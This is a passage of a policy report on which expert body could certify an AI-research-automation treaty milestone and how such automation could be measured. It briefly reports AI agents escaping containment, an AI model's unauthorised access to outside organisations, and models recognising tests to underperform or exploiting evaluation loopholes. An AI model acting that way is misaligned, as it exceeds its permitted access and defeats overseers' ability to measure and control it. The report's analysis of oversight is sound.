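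The independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response in 2021 thought the evidence would have justified declaring an emergency on 22 January 2020, about a week before the WHO did. A week's delay matters in an epidemic, but the panel was more critical of what followed. It called February 2020 a lost month because so many countries waited to see what would happen. A declaration lets the WHO issue recommendations, but governments are free to ignore them, and many did. An earlier declaration would therefore have helped only the governments that were prepared to act on it.

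Governments then spent two years negotiating amendments to the regulations and adopted them on 1 June 2024. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. They added a new top level, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that meets further conditions, rather than the intermediate level the committee had wanted. One condition, in the text published by the Council of the EU, is that the event "is causing, or is at high risk of causing" substantial social or economic disruption. The words "at high risk" allow a declaration before the harm occurs. A treaty drafter worried about the evidence dilemma could borrow them, but this would lead to arguments over what counts as high.

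The Director-General still decides, and governments still control their own borders, schools and hospitals. The United States started the process of amending the rules, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, but it rejected the amendments in July 2025 under a new administration.

The Director-General can also declare an emergency when most of the experts oppose it. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration and six favoured it, and Tedros declared an emergency anyway. Waiting for a majority might have delayed the response. But a treaty that let one official override the experts would depend heavily on who held the post, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree on that person for long.

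### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act is the case closest to this report's subject, because its scientific panel deals with the same models and companies that an AI treaty would. The Act puts heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include its size, training data and number of registered users.

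The definition is relative, so the leading models will always meet it, however capable they are. That suits a regulator who wants to monitor the most advanced models, but treaty parties could not use it to determine whether AI had reached a fixed milestone.

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The company may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the classification stands. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil want in their draft treaty. When the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

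Article 68 creates the scientific panel, which advises on classifying and evaluating models. Its 60 members began renewable two-year terms on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. These rules are stricter than the UN Panel's. Even so, the membership overlaps with other expert groups. The European Commission lists Bengio, for whom this is a third such body, and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises.

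The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, under Article 90. It may send one to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. The Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, so an alert can start an inquiry but imposes no new duty on the company by itself. Suspicion is a low standard, but a sensible one here. If a needless inquiry does a hundredth of the harm of a missed danger, the panel should send an alert whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above about 1%.

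Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office can ask the panel for more information, and has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it.

### What the EU panel can find out

The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. With the support of a third of the panel, a member whom the Commission has appointed as rapporteur for a task may ask the Commission to do so. The AI Office then has two weeks, again, to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the company hands over documents, only the rapporteur and up to two other contributors may see them. At most three of the 60 people voting on an alert would have read the evidence obtained this way, and the rest would have to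 trust their account of it.

Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they apparently still need the Commission to appoint a rapporteur before they can request a company's data. So the Commission, which receives the alert, also has considerable control over the evidence for it.

The Commission's own powers are much greater. It can demand information from companies and, with help from outside experts, evaluate models through direct technical access, including to source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). If it finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

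No qualified alert has become public. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. This does not quite prove that the panel has sent none, because the list of documents its secretariat must publish does not include alerts. A treaty that copied the procedure would be better if it required publication, at least after the office has decided, because otherwise the office could close an inconvenient alert without anyone outside knowing.

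The panel has, however, played a part in the Act's first contested case. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement. It then contributed questions for the companies, including one about every instance in which a model had breached containment.

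*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents escaped during training and evaluation. A model that breaks into another company's systems is arguably no longer just being tested, but a court may still apply the exemption.

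The outcome matters a great deal for AI research automation because a developer could keep its best model in-house and use it only to build the next one. If the exemption covered such a model, the AI Office could have trouble demanding information about the activity that a research trigger is meant to catch. The AI Office is at least following the subject. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a separate group of interested organisations, on the automation of AI research and development.

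Uuk also describes an open letter complaining that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to verify them. On 24 November, 131 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, the Commission was still gathering information. The UN Panel, which has no legal powers, had published its brief after 67 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since an enforcer must build a case that would survive in court, but so would a certifier whose rulings stopped companies from training models.

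### Who draws the legal consequence

In the ozone, health and AI Act arrangements, experts report on the facts and a political or executive office decides what legally follows. That office is the meeting of the parties for ozone, the Director-General for health and the Commission for the AI Act. The split makes sense because how much risk to accept is a political question, better settled by an office that can be voted out, overruled or sued. The experts are also a less attractive target for capture when someone else makes the final decision.

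The drawback is that the body receiving a finding can delay or decline to act on it. The ozone treaty's parties may take no action on a report, and the AI Office may close an alert without acting. In a treaty meant to take effect automatically, that discretion would reopen the negotiation that the trigger was supposed to settle in advance.

The famine committee is an exception to this pattern because its experts apply the threshold and announce the result themselves. Its findings can be quick and blunt, which is probably connected to the fact that governments have attached no duties to them. Article 51 is also an exception, but for a different reason. The developer's duty to notify begins when a model passes 10^25 operations, without an expert finding or an official decision, because a company can count its own operations. Kyoto's 55% rule worked in much the same way. Governments seem to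 accept automatic consequences when the trigger is simple arithmetic.

None of the four cases lets experts make a yes-or-no ruling that automatically has legal force. Four cases cannot prove that governments would never allow this, particularly as few treaties have needed a capability milestone before. But the drafters of an AI treaty with such a provision could not copy it from any of the four.

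The ozone treaty's voting rule may be the best part to borrow. A treaty could let experts report on the milestone and then require separate majorities of the states that host frontier developers and of those that don't. This would give each group a say without giving every member a veto. It would not help much if only the United States and China hosted frontier developers, because a majority of two states requires both, so each would have a veto.

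The table sets the four bodies and the two AI bodies against the six tests for a certifier.

| Body | Defined threshold | Mandate | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence | Acceptance by states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol panels | None; the parties choose the cuts | Advise; the parties' decision binds | National data, checked against the air | About 14 months from proposal to effect | Good, though some experts come from industry | Nearly universal |
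| Famine Review Committee | Three numbers | Confirms famine; no duty follows | Depends on those who control the area | One week after the last data in Gaza | Outside experts | Often contested by the government concerned |
| WHO emergency committees | Defined in words, without numbers | Advise; the Director-General decides | Mostly reports from the affected state | Days | Outside experts, chosen by the Director-General | 196 states, but the US rejected the new rules |
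| EU scientific panel | 10^25 operations, plus broad criteria | Alerts on suspicion; the Commission decides | Through the Commission, for up to three members | Two weeks to answer a complete alert | No employees of AI providers | EU law only; no American or Chinese consent |
| Safety Report | None | Assessment only | Mostly published research | Yearly, with shorter updates | Writers control the text; UK secretariat | No US nominee for the 2026 edition |
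| UN Panel | None | Assessment only | Published research and disclosures | Yearly; one brief 26 days after the main evidence | No government instructions; company staff and donors allowed | Broad, but the US objects |

The Safety Report and the UN Panel are weakest on access to evidence. The EU panel has a narrow route to company records because a regulator with legal powers backs it, and neither of the other two has anything comparable. They are not obviously worse than the other bodies on speed or independence, and the UN Panel has broader support than the EU panel could have.

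## Whether AI research automation can be measured from outside

A legal right to company records would help a certifier only if it knew what to measure in them. Outsiders can measure fairly well what a released AI model can do on a set task. They know much less about how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI, and the companies themselves have not settled on a way to measure it. A company can therefore meet the hypothetical clause ("when AI carries out most AI research at any company") under one measure while failing it under another.

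### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known public measure is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

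Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks half the time and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. A milestone in hours would therefore mean little without a success rate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably do half-hour programming tasks, while *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes systems that can complete software tasks taking an expert more than an hour. Differences in the required success rate may partly explain why these figures differ.

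METR's time horizon test is also running out of tasks that the strongest models can't do. In February 2026, METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% range from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 16 months of progress, and stronger models have come out since. METR could add longer tasks, but to time a task that takes a month, it would have to pay several people for a month each.

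Scores also depend on how much computing a tester pays for. Testers usually compare models at a fixed level of spending. A METR research note, *Metrics of model ability* (2026), explains that this works well if scores level off at fairly low spending, but less well if they keep climbing. Testers may keep spending low on purpose, because at higher spending the models would all score near the top and nobody could tell them apart. A frontier developer with a large budget could then get much more research out of a model than an outside test suggested.

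RE-Bench, the set of AI research engineering tasks that the UN Panel cited, is closer to the subject of the clause. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced it in 2024 with seven tasks, such as making code run faster, and compared AI agents with 61 human experts. Given two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and given 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. These results are too old to describe today's models, but they are useful to a drafter because whether AI did better than people at AI research depended on the time allowed.

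Both tests supply the problem and the scoring method, but choosing these is a large part of what researchers do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated their work in practice. A model may be able to do a job that its developer still gives to people out of caution or habit.

Tests on a company's own work are more realistic, but their results vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, 79% of checks on training runs, and 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The unweighted average of these success rates is exactly 50%. If a treaty defined "most" as an average success rate above half, the ruling would depend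 on how the tasks were weighted.

### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial avoids some of these problems because it randomizes access to AI while people do real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published by METR in 2025, reports the best-known one. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

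The slowdown METR measured is out of date because the tools are now far better. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more worrying for a certifier, because companies still rely on what staff say. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated a median fourfold gain. They may have been much more accurate than METR's developers, but nobody had run a trial to check.

Such trials are also becoming harder to run. When METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably those where AI helped least. At a frontier developer, a trial would mean making some researchers work without AI for weeks while competitors kept using it, and a company seems unlikely to agree to that unless a treaty required it.

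Surveys of scientists in other fields give more modest figures. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, which in a 45-hour week means doing the same work about 18% faster. They also reported a strong demand for ways to check AI's output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI had made ideas easier to generate.

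Even a perfect trial would measure how much AI speeds up research, which can differ from how much of the research it automates. If an agent halves the time each experiment takes, research speeds up even though a person still directs every experiment. And AI could take over a job completely without speeding up research if the laboratory's progress was limited by computing power.

### What companies count

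Chan and colleagues want companies and outsiders to track other quantities, including the share of AI research spending that goes on capital, such as computing power, instead of people. OpenAI has published some figures of this kind. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents therefore put in 76% of the hours, up from less than half before June.

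Measured by cost, the result could be quite different. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day. If that researcher cost OpenAI $2,400 a day (an invented figure), AI would make up 20% of the combined cost. For the heaviest tenth of users, who used more than $7,000 of AI a day, the share would be about three quarters at the same researcher cost.

Neither calculation shows who was in charge. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the six phases of a scheme by Epoch AI, a research group: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All the categories grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the output. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A drafter could use these phases to write a clause that required AI to do most of the work in, say, five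 of the six, which would be much harder to meet just by writing a lot of code.

OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in its data. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks with an unclear outcome. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. One of the more persuasive signs was that researchers were asking for less technical help in an internal channel. Several teams that held office hours for such questions had also seen attendance fall, and one had stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

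In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI itself had set the milestone, defined it and measured whether it was met. The claim fits the data on interventions only because the definition allows for human direction. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the definition of that goal will matter much more.

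On 18 November, OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which separates inputs, such as agent use, from the research process and from outputs, such as code, experiments and a capability index. The distinction is useful because a large gain at one stage can produce a smaller gain at the next. At Anthropic, engineers' output per quarter had risen eightfold by May 2026, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. Its research staff estimated their own gain at fourfold, and the threshold that the company declared met in November was only a doubling of the pace of progress.

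People who agree on such figures can still disagree about what they mean. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop that the Washington research centre CSET held in July 2025, notes that some observers see companies' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Google DeepMind and the invented clause

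Google's disclosure in October 2026 is a good test of the clause. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The clause had taken effect if writing code counts as carrying out research, but it was nowhere near taking effect if AI has to do the work without human help, since AI made only about 12% of the changes that way.

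Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but says AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. Across the company, AI generates 75% of new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later, so a treaty triggered when AI generates "most code" would have taken effect around the end of 2025.

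| Measure | Figure | Would the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Google: new code that AI generates | 75% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind: code changes without human steering or contribution | About 12% | No |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration of research as a whole | Not significant | No |
| OpenAI: agents' share of working hours | 76% | Yes |
| OpenAI: agents' share of the median researcher's combined cost (invented salary) | 20% | No |

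Google DeepMind also tracks its models' capabilities on an internal index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited extra computing power and organisational investment, not AI. An outsider could have spotted the jump but not checked the explanation. Public indexes can also show that progress has sped up without showing why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on a broad index rose 90% faster from April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% from October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A certifier that took faster progress as proof of automated research would have been misled.

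In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve successor systems.

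The two accounts could both be true. Seven weeks is a fairly long time in AI, and AI can be a major help without measurably speeding up the whole process. But Google had an incentive to give each answer where it did. It wrote the October account for a safety report, where a finding of strong acceleration could call for stronger safeguards, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining why the laboratory was releasing models so quickly. A certifier would need the underlying records to know how much of the difference was real. The treaty should also specify which kind of company statement counts as evidence.

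### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

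Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage one piece at a time (a piece is a word or part of one) and records the probability *p* that the model had assigned to the piece that actually came next. For *N* pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × sum of ln *p*)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing at random among eight options.

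Measuring how well a model predicts a secret text has advantages for a certifier. Inspectors could bring the text and have a score the same day, without relying on anyone's judgment. The score changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a test with right and wrong answers stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute does not account for.

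Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, can make the model a much better researcher without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit would have an obvious way around it.

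The objection about gaming also looks strong. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look worse, which is easy to arrange. If the model moves a tenth of the probability it gives each correct piece of text in a test to wrong ones, every *p* falls by 10% and perplexity rises by 11%, but its best guess will usually stay the same, so it remains almost as useful. Inspectors could reduce this problem by testing the copy of the model that the company's researchers use. They would also have to allow for models that divide text differently. Two models can predict a passage equally well yet have perplexities of 7.4 and 13.5 if the first divides it into 1,300 pieces and the second into 1,000. Measuring per character would remove this difference.

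It is also unclear how perplexity would show how far AI exceeds human ability. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even quite small models predicted the next word better than people did, years before any model could do useful research. The limits would have to be based on a known relation between perplexity and more practical abilities, and reinforcement learning keeps changing that relation.

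For the invented clause, an unusually low perplexity could at most justify a closer look at a model, because perplexity would be the same whether the company used the model for all of its research or for none.

### Unreleased models and models that recognise tests

The models that matter most for research automation may never reach the public. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for expecting companies to withhold the models were that a release would help competitors and that scarce computing power would be more valuable in research than in serving customers. Others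 thought companies needed the revenue too much to withhold them. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so their views may not be typical, but a certifier could not safely assume that companies have nothing more capable than the models they sell.

Monitoring a company's computing from outside would not fill the gap. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence of critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. An inspector who could see only the total would have missed one of the company's more important events that year.

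Even with access to the right model, a tester may get the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A tester could get a false "no" from a model that recognises a test and holds back, or a false "yes" from one that cheats its way to a high score. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so developers are at least looking for the first problem. For research automation, the best protection may be to rely less on tests, because a model cannot easily hide how many of last month's experiments it ran if inspectors have reliable logs.

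### What METR's access added

METR's work on Anthropic gives some idea of how much difference privileged access makes. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

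METR based some of its reasoning on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of that version might have agreed with METR about the level of risk but given too much credit to monitoring, and too little to the models' limits, for keeping it low. As models improve, those limits will offer less protection, so safety will depend more on monitoring.

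Even with access, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It also remained unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in its November assessment of research speed at Anthropic.

The terms of the November assessment are worth copying. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Governments reading a ruling made on these terms would at least know how much they were taking on trust. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also calls for independent evaluation and "tiered disclosure", in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. It notes that there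 is no consensus on the best way to model AI risks, partly because engineers cannot list the ways a general-purpose AI system may fail, as they can for a reactor.

### Whether the AI security institutes could do the measuring

National institutes have more technical staff than either scientific panel, and some have tested models before release. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, with both companies taking part voluntarily. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, so the two governments have already worked together on measuring something close to AI research automation.

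The institutes' international network began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is important to know before a treaty depends on a score. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the exercise did not show whether a company would let a foreign institute test its best unreleased system.

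The network could supply a standard test of research ability, with an agreed budget, a secret set of tasks and a human baseline. The British institute, AISI, already has human baselines in other fields. It reports that models first matched its experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed them by up to 60%. A similar baseline for AI research would let governments define a milestone as a score, such as matching skilled researchers on month-long projects. This would be expensive, but much less so than a mistaken pause.

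Auditors are better suited than testers to determine whether AI does most of the research at a company. They would need to sample projects and record who chose each experiment and who judged the result. No institute appears to have done this, and no treaty gives one the right to do it. The American institute would be the natural one to start, since most frontier developers are in the United States, but China would have little reason to accept its figures. A joint team with inspectors from both countries would be more credible, but the companies would probably resist it more than anything else in the treaty.

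## Votes, disputes over neutrality and expert opinion

Even an accurate measure of AI research automation would be of little use to a treaty if the main AI powers rejected the body applying it. Most governments, but not the United States, have accepted the UN Panel as an adviser. Governments have never voted on whether either panel could make binding rulings.

### How governments voted on the UN Panel

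The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's terms of reference on 26 August 2025 without a vote, which means only that no member asked for one. Less than six months later, the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the Panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

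The margin is less reassuring than it looks, because each country had one vote even though most frontier developers are American. If the Assembly had weighted votes by AI computing power, as the Kyoto Protocol weighted ratifications by emissions, the appointments might well have failed.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), she called the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "non-transparent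 way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The charge of overreach seems exaggerated, since the Panel only assesses evidence and the United Nations describes the Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. But if a treaty allowed a Panel finding to stop American companies from training models, the charge would be much more accurate. Making the Panel a certifier would therefore strengthen the main American argument against it.

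Ukraine supports the Panel and joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but abstained because it had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject just one. A treaty could let each party strike a few candidates before the appointments, as the parties to some arbitrations do. The United States and China would then each have some influence over who serves on the certifying panel, but neither could choose the members alone.

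China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, mostly want the Panel to help poorer countries. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc, called for fair inclusion in AI governance and regretted that anyone had requested a vote. These are good reasons to support an adviser, but they have little bearing on whether to support a certifier. A developing country that hoped for cheaper and better AI might see a pause in training as a loss.

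The bloc was still friendly toward the panel in June, when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), records the Uruguayan delegate, speaking for Uruguay at that point, welcoming "such an impartial panel". The bloc's own statement described the panel as a representative, evidence-based body that provides assessments.

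At the same meeting, Ressa said that members had found it remarkably easy to agree across national lines. But she also said that consensus had a drawback, because 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and she called their report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Requiring consensus would also delay certification. Suppose the evidence for a milestone convinces one more member every nine days. A majority of 21 would be convinced after about six months, but all 40 only after about a year.

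### The American position since the talks with China

The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, as Bengio confirmed, although it had backed the first. About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including China, the UK and the EU. The US change of position probably had more to do with the new administration than with the science, since the writers had finished the first edition's main text before President Trump took office. The same administration has also left the IPCC.

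The US government seems much more willing to accept a pause on AI models that it controls than one that an outside panel could start. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise this as executive discretion without any statutory process.

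US relations with China over AI looked poor during the summer, when Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* described China as building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. They have since improved somewhat. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

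According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this commitment. It is the most specific one either side has described, but the UN Panel could not assess it because the Panel's mandate excludes military AI.

There is no public sign that the talks have changed the American view of either panel. They do show that the United States will discuss limits on AI with the rival it had in mind in February, when Lovelace said the country would work with "like-minded nations". It now seems a little more plausible that the two governments would jointly appoint a certifier. The UN Panel's chances seem about the same as before.

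### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate the Manchester Compact. The compact would call for measures including human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

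It is not clear who would do the checks, and neither panel seems to have a role in them so far. Naming either panel would be awkward for Britain. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs support from the United States and China, and the United States has rejected the UN Panel and declined to back the latest Safety Report. The UK AI Security Institute has more experience of testing models, but other governments might not regard a British agency as independent in a British scheme. Incident reporting would be an easier place to start. The UN Panel could compare the reports and look for patterns without ruling on anything.

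### Company employees and donors

According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments widely agreed during the negotiations that the UN Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies. Oweke adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

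The usual reply is that members serve in a personal capacity and that a panel on AI needs people who know how the industry works. The UN also seems to have done more about conflicts of interest than the panel's founding resolution required. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentary on expert appointments, reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interests before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Kahl presents this as good practice, though the public cannot read the individual declarations.

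Four members out of 40 are probably not a serious problem for an annual report, but they could be in a close vote. If a ruling needed 21 votes and the four voted together, they would decide the result whenever 17 to 20 of the other 36 members voted yes. If the ruling needed consensus, any one of them could block it. A certifier should exclude employees of the companies its ruling would affect, though it could still call them as witnesses.

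Excluding them would not remove the industry's influence on the evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about capabilities. The Panel may have had little choice but to rely on this evidence, since few others can produce it, but it did not explain how it corrected for the source.

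The dispute about donors is harder to judge. On 25 September, four days after the Panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" (quotation marks in the original). No other outlet appears to have confirmed the story, so it deserves some caution. An acknowledged conflict shows that somebody had an interest in the outcome, but not that the interest changed a finding.

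The brief is some evidence against capture, because it drew attention to a serious failure at OpenAI. But Tucker and colleagues think it treated the company leniently, because its focus on misaligned models shifted attention away from corporate liability. They do not say that donors caused this. In their earlier article, they wrote that the lack of detail about funding was "not evidence of capture" but was a reason for the Panel to publish more.

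Complete separation from donors and institutions may be unrealistic in such a small field. Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, discloses grants from the Omidyar Network, which is also listed among the Panel's funders. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. These ties do not make the criticism wrong, and readers can allow for them because the website disclosed them.

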